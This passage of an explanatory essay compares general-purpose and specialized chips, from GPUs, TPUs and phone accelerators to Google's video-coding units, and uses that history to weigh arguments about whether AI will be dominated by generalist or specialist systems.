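The more of the job a chip fixes in hardware, the shorter its workload lifetime tends to be. GPUs and TPUs roughly fix matrix multiplication, which has been the main work of neural networks for as long as people have run them on GPUs. Sohu fixes the transformer, the main design for most of a decade. The HC1 fixes an individual model, and models often last a year or two before something better replaces them. The HC1's reported tenfold lead over Cerebras suggests that fixing more can still bring large gains,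 but its maker has much less time to recover the chip's cost.

### The hardware lottery

AI workloads have probably stayed stable partly because of the chips they run on. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good or better.

A lack of suitable hardware held neural networks back for decades, until GPUs made deep learning practical. By 1989 researchers had most of the methods that deep learning uses, but CPUs were bad at matrix multiplication, and most of the special AI machines of the 1980s suited languages such as Lisp and Prolog. Some research groups built chips for neural networks in the 1990s. Hooker argues that these didn't last because custom silicon was too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market. Meanwhile, most AI researchers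 worked on systems of logical rules, which suited the computers and languages they had.

Since then the lottery has favoured neural networks, and other ideas may be losing. Hooker's main example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It replaces some of the usual matrix arithmetic with operations that, as Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google reported in 2019, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. On the same budget, a researcher would have had far fewer attempts to make a capsule network work than an ordinary one. Capsule networks might have failed anyway, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

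Chip designers favor operations that are already popular, such as matrix multiplication. Hooker cites Jeff Dean of Google for the reason, which is that a chip pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Once the chips exist, researchers have another reason to keep using matrix multiplication, because new methods that rely on it have cheap, fast hardware and others don't. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same thing may be happening with language models, where chips built for transformers could put text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage over several steps, at a disadvantage.

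AI research also influences chip design. Mixture-of-experts models spread even though most AI chips had been designed for networks that use all their weights, and chip designers then adjusted. Hooker expected something similar for methods that skip unnecessary weights, because the savings were large and researchers agreed that the methods worked. Hardware therefore seems to slow unfamiliar ideas more than it blocks them. An idea with a large enough advantage can still succeed, most likely on flexible chips first, as deep learning did.

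Nearly a decade of transformers is weaker evidence that AI workloads are naturally stable than it looks, because some of that stability comes from the money invested in chips that run transformers well. This helps the owners of such chips as long as everyone else is in the same position. If someone finds a much better method that runs on GPUs, the chips with the least flexible circuits will lose their value first.

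### Who buys what in late 2026

Nvidia still sells far more AI hardware than anyone else. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, more than twice the $51.2 billion of a year earlier. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production.

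Sales to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, rose by 71 percent to $60.1 billion, while sales to other cloud providers, industry and other businesses rose by 195 percent to $47.5 billion. Hyperscalers are also the ones that design their own chips, so slower growth in sales to them is consistent with custom chips replacing some GPUs. The difference could also come from new AI cloud companies starting from a small base.

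Google's sales of TPUs are much smaller than Nvidia's chip sales but growing quickly. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* reports that Google first included sales of TPU hardware in its cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, told investors that Google's TPU sales were twice the chip sales of its nearest rival among the big cloud companies. The bank Morgan Stanley estimated in August that TPUs would bring in $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028. The 2027 estimate is only about a fifth of what Nvidia's data-centre business would earn in a year at its current rate. But sales figures understate how much computing TPUs do, because they leave out the many TPUs that Google uses itself.

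Several of the largest AI companies use both kinds of chip:

- Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs. According to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*, it has agreed to use a further 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, but Amazon remains its main partner for training, and the two have worked on a cluster of a million chips called Project Rainier. It has also agreed to use a gigawatt of Nvidia systems.
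- OpenAI announced a partnership in 2025 to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. It has since designed its own Jalapeño chip, and in October 2026 it said it planned to buy TPUs.
- Meta designs its own MTIA chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that it now has TPUs too.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Oracle has become the first major cloud company besides Google to offer TPUs. He also reports that about $400 billion of the commitments in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, are tied to TPUs. These are plans to spend, which companies can delay or renegotiate, but they do show that buyers with billions of dollars at stake consider TPUs good enough for the most demanding AI work.

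The growth of TPUs may owe as much to the price of GPUs as to the efficiency of custom chips. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8 percent in the latest quarter. Morgan Stanley expects about 30 percent on TPU sales. At those margins, two systems that each cost $1,000 to make would sell for about $4,000 and $1,430. The TPU system would be cheaper per unit of work even if it did only half as much work as the GPU system. This comparison is rough because Nvidia's margin covers all its products. Still, the growth of TPUs is only partly evidence for specialization, since a new maker of ordinary GPUs could also win customers by accepting lower profits.

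GPU makers have started to buy more specialized designs. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan 48 kat daha hızlı! AMD, yapay zeka modellerini silikona taşıyor* reports that Nvidia made a $20 billion deal for Groq's assets. Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities* reports that in March 2026 Nvidia presented an AI system based on Groq's technology. AMD, the second-largest GPU maker, completed its purchase of Taalas in November for up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on conditions that Taalas still has to meet.

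Neither company is replacing its GPUs. AMD plans to run particular models on Taalas's chips and everything else on its Instinct GPUs, but it hasn't announced when such products will go on sale. It expects GPUs to keep most of the AI market because they can run new models as soon as developers release them.

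## General cores directing specialized accelerators

Phones have long combined general and specialized hardware, as AMD now plans to do for AI. They usually do this on a single chip, called a system-on-chip, where a CPU, a GPU and a collection of accelerators share one main memory.

### Inside a phone chip

Apple introduced the A20 Pro, the chip in the iPhone 18 Pro, on 9 September 2026. KNTS's *Apple A20 Pro* lists a six-core CPU, a seven-core GPU and a Neural Engine (a unit for running neural networks) made of two 16-core halves. These counts are a poor guide to size, because "core" means something different in each unit. The GPU's cores also contain small circuits for neural networks, much like the tensor cores in Nvidia's GPUs.

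Photographs of the bare silicon show more of the units. In one of the A19, the previous year's chip, AppleInsider points out an image signal processor, which turns the camera sensor's readings into pictures, and a display engine, which sends images to the screen. Phone chips also have a modem, circuits for compressing and playing video, and many smaller units. *Gables*, a 2019 paper by Hill and Janapa Reddi on designing such chips, cites an estimate of over 30 units on an advanced chip.

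The CPU and its caches take up an estimated 15 to 30 percent of a phone chip's area, and the cores alone take up less. Frumusanu (2018), in *TechInsights Publishes Apple A12 Die Shot*, labelled the parts of the A12, an older iPhone chip. A reader commenting at AnandTech calculated that one large and one small CPU core together covered 3 percent of its 83 square millimetres. All six of the A12's CPU cores, two large and four small, covered about 7 percent.

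### One photograph

Google's Pixel 3 phone, from 2018, had an image processor called the Pixel Visual Core. It ran HDR+, a method that combines several frames taken in quick succession so that both the bright and the dark parts of a scene keep their detail. Hill and Janapa Reddi list ten kinds of unit in a phone, and an HDR+ photograph uses six of them. Phones divide the work differently, but it goes roughly like this:

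| Step | Unit that does it | What the CPU does |
|---|---|---|
| Show the scene on the screen before the shot | Image signal processor, scaler and display engine | Runs the camera app, sets focus and exposure, and reserves memory for the frames |
| Combine the frames | Pixel Visual Core | Notices the tap on the shutter button and tells the unit where the frames are |
| Compress the picture | JPEG encoder | Starts the encoder when the combined picture is ready |
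| Save the file | Storage controller | Names the file, adds the date and place, and updates the photo gallery |

The CPU processes few of the pixels itself. When a specialized unit finishes, it sends the CPU an interrupt, a signal that makes the CPU pause its current work. The CPU then starts the next unit. It also runs the code that handles problems such as full storage and disruptions such as an incoming call.

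The Pixel Visual Core did HDR+ processing five times as fast as the phone's main processor on a tenth of the power, so it used about a fiftieth of the energy per photograph. The main processor could have done the same arithmetic, but the user would have waited longer and lost more battery charge.

### Why idle units cost little

Most specialized accelerators are idle most of the time. This is less wasteful than it looks, because a chip can't run all its transistors at once anyway. Since Dennard scaling ended around 2005, shrinking a transistor has cut its power use by a smaller proportion than its area. Suppose a new generation fits twice as many transistors on a chip, and each uses 35 percent less power. Running all of them takes 2 × 0.65 = 1.3 times the old power. If the chip can't get rid of any more heat than before, only about 77 percent of its transistors can run at full speed at once.

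In the interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (Muehlhauser 2013), Esmaeilzadeh defines "dark silicon" as the fraction of a chip that has to be off at any time because of power limits. The dark part can change from moment to moment, so a chip can switch off its video circuits while it takes a photograph and its camera circuits while it plays a film.

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, estimated how much of a chip would have to stay dark, or powered off. They fitted curves for speed, power and area to data on real processors, applied two forecasts of how transistors would improve, and searched for the best combination of cores at each step. Under the more optimistic forecast, 21 percent of a chip would be dark with 22-nanometre transistors and more than half with 8-nanometre ones. By 2024, chips would run parallel programs 7.9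 times as fast as at the start under that forecast and 3.7 times as fast under the more cautious one, compared with 32 times if speed had doubled five times. Chips built from many small GPU-like cores faced the same limit.

These were projections, and *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) disputed that designers had to leave cores switched off. Designers can also run more of the chip at a lower speed, which *Is dark silicon useful?* (Taylor, 2012) calls dim silicon. Either way, power is scarcer than area, and Taylor argues that designers can therefore use area more freely.

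A chip's power limit makes it less wasteful to include an accelerator that is usually idle. Suppose a video decoder takes up 2 percent of a phone chip and uses 0.1 watts, while the CPU would need 1 watt for the same work. Someone who watches two hours of video a day saves 1.8 watt-hours, about 12 percent of a 15 watt-hour battery. For the other 22 hours, the decoder is off and uses almost no power. The designer could have put another CPU core in the same space, but when the phone was busy, the power limit would often have kept that core off or slowed the others down.

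Chip area still costs money, which gives Apple a reason to shrink its chips. According to Notebookcheck, its top phone chip went from 105 square millimetres in the A18 Pro to 98.6 in the A19 Pro. Each accelerator also costs money to design, but phone makers can spread that cost over many chips. Hill and Janapa Reddi report that the industry ships more than a billion chips for mobile devices a year, and that designers have to guess about three years ahead which accelerators will be useful.

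Dark silicon therefore favours specialized units only for common, predictable work. Esmaeilzadeh told Muehlhauser that designing ASICs for so many quickly changing applications was infeasible, and recommended programmable accelerators such as GPUs and FPGAs as a compromise.

### Finding the bottleneck

Adding a fast accelerator can make a job slower. *Gables* provides a simple model for predicting when this happens. The model treats the chip as several units that work at the same time and share one memory.

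A unit that does W operations, and manages I operations for each byte it moves to or from memory, has to move W/I bytes. If it can do P operations a second and its link can carry B bytes a second, it needs

max(W/P, W/(I × B)) seconds.

The shared memory's time is the total bytes moved by all the units, divided by the bytes it can deliver per second. The whole job takes as long as the slowest unit or the memory, whichever takes longer. Amdahl's law instead adds the times of the parts because it assumes they run one after another.

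Hill and Janapa Reddi work through an example with a CPU that does 40 billion operations a second and a GPU that does 200 billion. The links to the CPU and the GPU carry 6 and 15 billion bytes a second, and the memory delivers 10 billion. The CPU does 8 operations per byte because it reuses data from its caches. The GPU at first does only 0.1 operations per byte. The table gives the times for a job of 100 billion operations.

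| Design | CPU | GPU | Memory | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU does everything | 2.5 s | idle | 1.25 s | 2.5 s |
| GPU does three quarters | 0.6 s | 50 s | 75 s | 75 s |
| Same, with memory three times as fast | 0.6 s | 50 s | 25 s | 50 s |
| GPU does 8 operations per byte, and memory is twice as fast as at first | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |

Giving most of the work to a GPU that was five times as fast made the job 30 times slower, because the GPU had to move 750 billion bytes to do its share. Faster memory helped only until the GPU's own link became the bottleneck. The last design works because the GPU has enough memory of its own to reuse data, so it moves one-eightieth as many bytes. Hill and Janapa Reddi concede that getting a program to reuse data this well is "easier said than done".

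The general pattern was tested on a Snapdragon 835, a Qualcomm phone chip. At one operation per byte, moving work from the CPU to the GPU slowed the job down. At 1,024 operations per byte, the GPU made it 39 times as fast. The test program didn't use the CPU's instructions for handling several numbers at once. Using them would have reduced the GPU's lead in raw speed from 47 times to less than 10 times.

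Recording video can use most of a phone's memory bandwidth. A 4K frame takes up about 12 million bytes, so recording 240 frames a second produces about 3 billion bytes a second. A noise filter that reads each frame and five earlier ones, then writes a cleaned-up frame, moves seven frames of data for each frame recorded. That comes to about 21 billion bytes a second, out of about 30 billion available to the whole phone. Chip designers therefore have to decide which parts of the chip get memory access first. Gruber (2019), in *Mobile GPU approaches to power efficiency*, explains that a phone's GPU typically gets lower priority for memory than the camera and the modem, which have to keep up with events in real time.

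The basic model leaves out coordination, so its results are upper limits. At 240 frames a second, the phone has about 4.2 milliseconds per frame. If the CPU took 0.1 milliseconds to hand each frame to each of five units, that would take up 12 percent of one core's time.

Different kinds of units are also harder to keep busy. With identical CPU cores, any idle core can take the next job in the queue. *The bright side of dark silicon* points out that a GPU can't easily share a queue with a CPU this way, because some jobs can't run on a GPU at all. Software has to decide in advance which unit gets which job, and a wrong guess leaves one unit idle while work piles up at another.

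### Google's video chips

Google ran into all these limits when it built its own video chips for YouTube. YouTube has to convert every upload into several sizes and formats because phones and televisions differ in what they can play. Newer formats make files smaller but take more computing. Compressing five seconds of 4K video in VP9, one of the newer formats, often took more than an hour of CPU time, so Google had used VP9 only for its most popular videos.

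*Warehouse-Scale Video Acceleration* (Ranganathan, Stodolsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the chip, called a video coding unit, or VCU. It has ten encoder cores for compressing video and three decoder cores for decompressing it. Google put 20 VCUs in each server. The table compares such a server with one that had only two Intel CPUs and another that also had four Nvidia T4 GPUs. Cost means the purchase price plus three years of running costs.

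| Server | H.264, million pixels a second | VP9, million pixels a second | H.264 work per unit of cost | VP9 work per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs only | 714 | 154 | 1× | 1× |
| With 4 GPUs | 2,484 | not available | 1.5× | not available |
| With 20 VCUs | 14,932 | 15,306 | 7.0× | 33.3× |

The paper's headline gain of 20 to 33 times applies to VP9. For H.264, an older format that CPUs handle much faster than VP9, the gain was 4 to 7 times. Google's engineers made these measurements and kept the details of their cost calculation confidential, but the gains in raw speed are so large that different cost assumptions would probably not reverse the result.

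The designers chose which steps to build into circuits based on how much computing each step needed and how settled its methods were. They chose compression first and decoding second. They left rate control, which sets how many bits each part of a video gets, in software on the server's CPU because its methods were still changing.

Because rate control ran in software, Google could improve it after the chips were in use. At first, the VCU's H.264 files were about 11.5 percent larger than those from the best software at the same quality, and its VP9 files were 18 percent larger. Over the following months, Google updated the rate control software until the same chips produced smaller files than the software encoders did. The encoding circuits stayed fixed and handle only H.264 and VP9, so Google would need software or another chip to produce a newer format such as AV1.

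Although the server existed only to run accelerators, its CPUs still handled network traffic, converted the sound, started each job and operated the accelerators. The designers estimated that this work would take 55 of the server's roughly 100 logical cores when it processed as much video as its network connection could carry. (A physical core that can run two threads counts as two logical cores.)

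The CPUs also took on work that the chips couldn't handle. In production, the decoder cores were a bottleneck, running at about 98 percent of capacity while some encoder cores waited for frames. Google changed its scheduling software to move some decoding to the CPUs, and decoder use fell to about 91 percent. If a VCU failed, the scheduler could send its work to another VCU or to ordinary software.

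A faulty chip could look available because it failed its jobs quickly, so the scheduler kept sending it more. The engineers had not expected this and fixed it in software. A program that detects a hardware fault now abandons all its work on that chip, and a new program must process a set of short test videos successfully before it accepts real ones.

### Control and arithmetic

In a phone or a Google video server, general and specialized processors divide the work rather than compete. The specialized units do most of the arithmetic, while the CPU schedules the work, runs whatever no accelerator covers and handles unexpected cases. AI models that call specialized tools have a similar structure.

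The CPU directs the other processors even when they are faster. On the Snapdragon 835, the GPU did up to 47 times as much arithmetic as the CPU, but the CPU still started the GPU's jobs. The CPU is in control because it runs the operating system, which shares the machine among programs, keeps them out of one another's memory and responds to interrupts. This work involves many small decisions that depend on what has just happened, and it includes running programs written after the chip was designed. GPUs are slow at code that branches this much, and a video encoder can't run it at all.

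Some of the control can also sit on the accelerator. Google's software puts each video encoding job in a queue, and a small general-purpose processor on the VCU sends it to any idle encoder core. This moves some of the coordination from the server's CPU to another general-purpose processor.

Even a small share of work outside the accelerators can limit the whole machine's speed, as Amdahl's law predicts, so a better CPU is still useful after most of the arithmetic has moved to accelerators. Work can also move between software and dedicated circuits. Rate control might one day become stable enough to build into a chip, and a new video format could send compression back to the CPUs until Google had a chip for it.

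## Arguments for generalist and for specialist AI

Google's video servers combine general-purpose CPUs with chips specialized for a single task. Writers on AI disagree about whether AI will end up as a similar mixture or be dominated by either generalists or specialists. Liron Shapira argues from the history of computer hardware. Others argue from biology, economics and mathematics, but many of their premises concern cost and competition, so those premises can also be tested against the history of chips.

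### Shapira's system that accepts any goal

In *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, Shapira observes that games and household appliances once had their own circuits but now have two layers, a chip that can run any program and a program for the particular job. Even *Breakout*, whose rules are simple enough for a fixed circuit, would run on a general chip if it were made today.

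Shapira attributes the change to the fact that video games, word processors and spreadsheets all take in information, follow rules and put out more information. A machine that can follow any rules can therefore do the work of all of them. He makes the same argument about goals. People use tools, including narrow AI systems, to bring about results they want, so a goal-complete AI, his term for one that can pursue any goal effectively, could replace all those tools. He cites GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote in 2023, as a sign that AI is heading that way, because it could handle a wider range of requests than any earlier software. He also cites the human brain, which natural selection produced without any plan.

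Shapira is mostly right that hardware converged on general chips if one counts kinds of product, since a general chip of some sort now runs most gadgets. But much of the heaviest computing has moved away from them. Bitcoin mines, AI data centres and video servers do most of their arithmetic outside the CPU, and even video games have moved most of their drawing from general chips to GPUs.

Shapira thinks that anyone with a good understanding of universality could have predicted the industry's shift half a century ago. But universality was just as true in 2013, when Bitcoin miners switched to chips that can do only one thing. Universality means that a general chip can replace a special one. Whether anyone makes the switch depends on price and speed, and arcade games probably switched to microprocessors because they had become cheap and fast enough.

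In the comments on his post, Shapira adds that a goal-complete AI would outperform narrower AIs as well as humans. The history of chips gives this claim little support. When a CPU and an ASIC use similar transistors and the same method, the ASIC is better at the task it was designed for. General chips overtook many specialized computers because the specialized ones still used older transistors, and PC chess programs overtook Deep Blue because they spent less time examining bad moves. If developers of specialized AI keep getting the same improvements as developers of general AI, then by analogy specialized AIs should stay ahead on their own tasks.

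### What the commenters objected to

A computer engineer who commented on the post said that a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that runs the Linux operating system, costs $5. When choosing parts for products, the engineer prefers a microcontroller, a much simpler one-chip computer, wherever it is good enough, because it is about $3 cheaper and fewer things can go wrong with it. The engineer expects companies to treat AI the same way, by shrinking a general model to a narrow one, restricting its inputs and freezing its weights before letting it control a machine.

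Shapira agreed that narrower AI would sometimes save people money. The microcontroller isn't really a counterexample to his claim, because it can run any program too. But engineers' habit of choosing microcontrollers suggests that builders buy the smallest general-purpose chip that can do the job, and the same habit in AI would lead to many small models rather than one large one.

They also disagreed about reliability. The engineer had looked at a water heater whose designer added a fuse in case the microcontroller left the heating element on. Shapira replied that the designer would probably have wanted the fuse with a simpler circuit too. Microcontrollers and fixed circuits are made of the same kinds of component, so switching between them hardly affected reliability, and software can catch some of its own errors. He conceded that the analogy would fail if general AI needed some unreliable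 component of its own, though he saw no reason to expect one. The history of chips can't settle this disagreement, because general processors were already dependable when they replaced fixed circuits, and the engineer's complaint was that current AI isn't.

Another commenter objected that pursuing a goal differs from running a program, because a program has a single correct output. Shapira answered that every analogy differs in some details. This detail matters, though, because a slow computer that imitates a fast one still gets the right answer, using only more time and energy, while a general AI that is less skilled than a specialist may get a worse result even with extra time.

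### Organisms, markets and limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, took the opposite side in February 2026. Their paper never discusses computer hardware, so the history of chips is a fairly independent check on its conclusions.

Proponents of specialist AI cite research on organisms that live in several environments. These generalists have traits for every environment but never the ideal combination for any one, so natural selection tends to favour organisms closely suited to local conditions. Chips have the same trade-off. A fast CPU uses thousands of times as much energy on a simple addition as the adder alone needs. But the argument ignores changing conditions. A species adapted to one habitat is at risk when that habitat disappears. Similarly, ASICs built to mine Monero could no longer do so after its developers changed the algorithm.

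Some advocates of specialist AI argue that markets work like natural selection. Firms that perform too badly disappear, and customers will avoid AI models that cost too much or make too many mistakes in the areas that matter to them. Chip buyers have been just as selective, but they didn't consistently choose specialist chips. Many left Lisp machines for cheaper general-purpose workstations. Competition favours whatever gives customers the most for their money, and in the 1980s and 1990s that was usually a general chip.

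Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. If one AI spends a fixed amount of energy learning a finite set of tasks and another divides the same amount among infinitely many, the second AI's energy per task shrinks toward zero. This rules out an AI that is good at literally everything. For a long but finite list, which AI does better depends on how much learning one task helps with another. They grant that learning tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. When tasks conflict, training on one can make the AI worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer.

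Resources don't always divide this way. The units on a phone chip share its area and design budget, but most are off at any moment, so extra accelerators take little power from the one in use.

The main success story for specialist AI is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers chose its training and network for that one task, and it set a new standard of accuracy. The closest equivalent in hardware is Anton, which simulates how proteins move and has kept a large lead over general-purpose machines. Both tasks depend on nature and don't change, so specialists should do well at them according to the rule of thumb. The success of AlphaFold and Anton is therefore weak evidence about tasks that keep changing.

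Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. They accept, however, that a single AI could match the specialists if it developed specialized parts inside itself, and they count mixture-of-experts models as an example. Chip makers have repeatedly taken the same approach, putting tensor cores in GPUs and dozens of accelerators in a phone chip. Hardware history therefore supports building specialized parts into one system much better than it supports building separate systems.

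"Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" has been proposed as a better goal than general AI. It means an AI that could learn to beat people at anything people do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Its measure is how quickly the AI acquires new skills. The equivalent for chips is retooling time, and Taalas's single-model chips make sense only because the company can replace them quickly. But many people would call an AI that could quickly learn any useful task a general AI, so the dispute is partly about what "general AI" means.

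### The No Free Lunch theorem

Their mathematical argument is the No Free Lunch theorem, which one of Shapira's commenters also used against him. David Wolpert's 1996 version, one of several, is about programs that learn from examples.

Suppose a program has seen photographs of cats with pointed ears and dogs with floppy ears, and must label two new animals, one with each kind of ear. A sensible rule labels the pointed-eared animal a cat and the floppy-eared one a dog, while a perverse rule does the reverse. The table shows how many of the two labels each rule gets right.

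| Pointed-eared animal is really a | Floppy-eared animal is really a | Sensible rule | Perverse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | Dog | 2 | 0 |
| Dog | Cat | 0 | 2 |
| Dog | Dog | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **1** | **1** |

If all four cases are equally likely, both rules get half the answers right. The theorem extends this to every method of learning and any number of examples, provided that every possible labelling is equally likely. Under that assumption, past examples give no information about future ones, so no method of learning from them can do better than another on average.

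Wolpert and William Macready published a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for search problems in 1997. If the scores of all the options are random, the options already tried reveal nothing about the rest, so no search method beats blind guessing. A commenter responding to Shapira applied this to goals, arguing that most possible goals would be something like putting every atom in the universe in an exact position, and that averaged over all possible goals, random actions do as well as a superintelligence. Shapira replied that general-purpose computers are useful despite having the same weakness, since most possible computations print nearly random strings of digits too long for any computer on Earth to produce.

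Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, explain why the theorem doesn't apply to real problems. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can produce a list of 1,000 labels that alternates between "cat" and "dog". If the labels are chosen by coin toss instead, the chance that a program of 500 bits or fewer could produce the list is less than one in 10¹⁵⁰. Almost all the lists the theorem averages over therefore have no pattern to learn.

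Real data have patterns, and some are common to very different subjects. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks were still biased toward the correct labels over random ones, although the tables had no visual structure.

Goldblum and colleagues start from the same theorem as Goldfeder and colleagues but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that one flexible learner biased toward simple explanations can handle a wide range of problems, and they note that transformers now do many tasks that once had their own methods. This only partly rebuts Goldfeder and colleagues, because a network that does well on many tasks may still do worse than the best specialist on each.

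The no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner needs assumptions about the problems it will face, but this applies to specialists as much as to generalists. Averaged over every possible world, even a protein specialist folds proteins no better than chance. The assumptions can also be very broad, so that one method beats another on every problem people care about and loses only on patternless ones. General-purpose chips depend on assumptions of this kind. A CPU's caches help only because programs tend to reuse the same data, which is true of spreadsheets, web browsers and most other software.

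### The reply from Hassabis and Musk

LeCun had already made the claim about human intelligence more bluntly on a podcast in late 2025, where he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

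Hassabis agreed with the practical implication of the No Free Lunch theorem that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from. His comparison with a Turing machine was about what brains and large AI models can learn in theory. LeCun had also said that people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore many possible moves. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

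Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and they take Hassabis's general intelligence to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task. In their view, people have neither because human time and memory are limited.

Universality has never protected CPUs from competition, so Hassabis's point about what a brain could learn in theory doesn't show that generalists will win in practice. LeCun's examples are no better as evidence for specialists. In February 2026 he mentioned route planning, chess and solving equations as things that computers do far better than people, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. But one ordinary PC can do all three by running different programs, so these examples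 suggest that people are narrower than a general-purpose computer. They don't show that a specialist beats a generalist.

Other researchers set a lower bar for the word "general". Johnson, of the University of California San Diego, quotes Chen, who was lead author on an article about the subject, as saying that general intelligence doesn't require perfection because no individual human can solve every problem. Engineers similarly call CPUs "general-purpose" even though they are poor at graphics, cryptocurrency mining and training neural networks, and no chip would be general by the standard that Goldfeder and colleagues apply to people.

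### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that AI as a whole could be general even if no single system was. In his model, people use many AI services, such as translation and image recognition, including one that develops new services. When a new task comes up, the existing services produce a new one for it. Drexler expected that by the time anyone could build a single agent able to do everything, the services would already be doing the same work, so the agent would offer no compelling value.

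Drexler distinguished learning a task from being competent at it. A person who learns to translate then does the translating, but in AI one system can learn the task and another can perform it. The chip industry already works this way, since a factory can print almost any circuit while each chip it makes may do only one job. Drexler also thought that a system with a narrow task need not have narrow knowledge. A translation service, for example, works better if it has broad knowledge of the world.

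The economist Robin Hanson responded in *How Lumpy AI Services?* by asking how "lumpy" the tasks are. A lumpy service covers a wide set of tasks that separate services would do much less efficiently. Hanson quotes three critics who expect large lumps:

- Peter McCluskey worries about delay. If people had to divide a job such as curing cancer into narrow goals and check each one, the cure might arrive hours or months later than it would from a single agent.
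- Rohin Shah expects services to come first and a single agent to beat them at most tasks later. His reason is that deep-learning systems that learn a whole job from end to end have tended to beat systems that people divided into parts.
- Another critic argues that if many services need similar abilities, it would be more efficient to merge them.

Hanson compares this with old predictions about companies. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms, and most scholars now think they were wrong. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to describe in a contract. Otherwise, buying it is usually more efficient. Hanson expects AI to follow similar rules, and notes that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure.

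Chip designers have faced the same choice between merging and separating. Nvidia merged its vertex and pixel processors, which fits the third critic's argument, but kept a separate circuit for the stable job of finding which pixels a triangle covers. Communication also affects the choice. Anton's designers put the network and the arithmetic on the same chips, and handing work to a faster GPU can slow a job down if it requires moving too much data. Designers therefore merge parts that need the same abilities or exchange a lot of data. Hardware provides no test of Shah's point, because nobody trains a chip end to end.

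### The cost of starting from scratch

More than four years after Drexler's report, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that it failed to account for foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. He thought the report gave the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task. Doing so is wasteful when training is expensive. In Barnett's example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a foundation model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion.

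| Tasks automated | A separate model for each | One adapted foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

Automating the first task costs the same with generalist or specialist AI, but generalist AI makes almost every later task cheap to automate. Barnett concluded that automation could spread through the economy quickly instead of one task at a time, and that only a few companies could afford to compete in foundation models.

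The history of chips supports the argument that general AI can spread its development costs across many users. Gamers, for example, paid for much of the development of the GPUs that scientists later used. FPGAs are perhaps the closest parallel, because customers share the cost of creating the chip and each pays separately only for its own design.

Barnett still expected specialization, because a large general model costs more to run. After adapting a model to a task, a company would want to compress it as far as it could while keeping the results acceptable. Translation might need a much smaller model than the work of a chief executive, which benefits from very broad abilities. Companies also give up generality for lower running costs when they replace general chips with an ASIC for a job that runs often enough.

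### Which premises hold for chips

The history of chips best supports the premises about efficiency and cost. Breadth reduces efficiency, as Goldfeder and colleagues say, and sharing a large fixed cost among many uses can outweigh that loss, as Barnett says. Drexler's idea of combining focused parts also works in hardware, as long as the parts don't have to exchange too much data. The same history contradicts predictions that either generalists or specialists will win everywhere. Bitcoin mining moved to specialized chips even though general ones could do it, contrary to what Shapira's argument would suggest. Lisp programmers switched from specialized chips to general ones, although competition is supposed to favor specialization.

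All four arguments also allow for a general system that makes specialists. Shapira expects a goal-complete AI to solve many problems by designing special hardware. Goldfeder and colleagues want an AI that quickly learns new skills, Drexler's services include one that develops the others, and Barnett's foundation model is the starting point for smaller models. They disagree mainly about which system then does the work. In computing, engineers run chip-design software on general-purpose processors, and the ASICs they design take over the jobs that are large and stable enough to repay the cost.

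## Where AI models differ from chips

Four quantities decided most of the contests between general and specialized chips. Each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Quantity | For a chip | For an AI system | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
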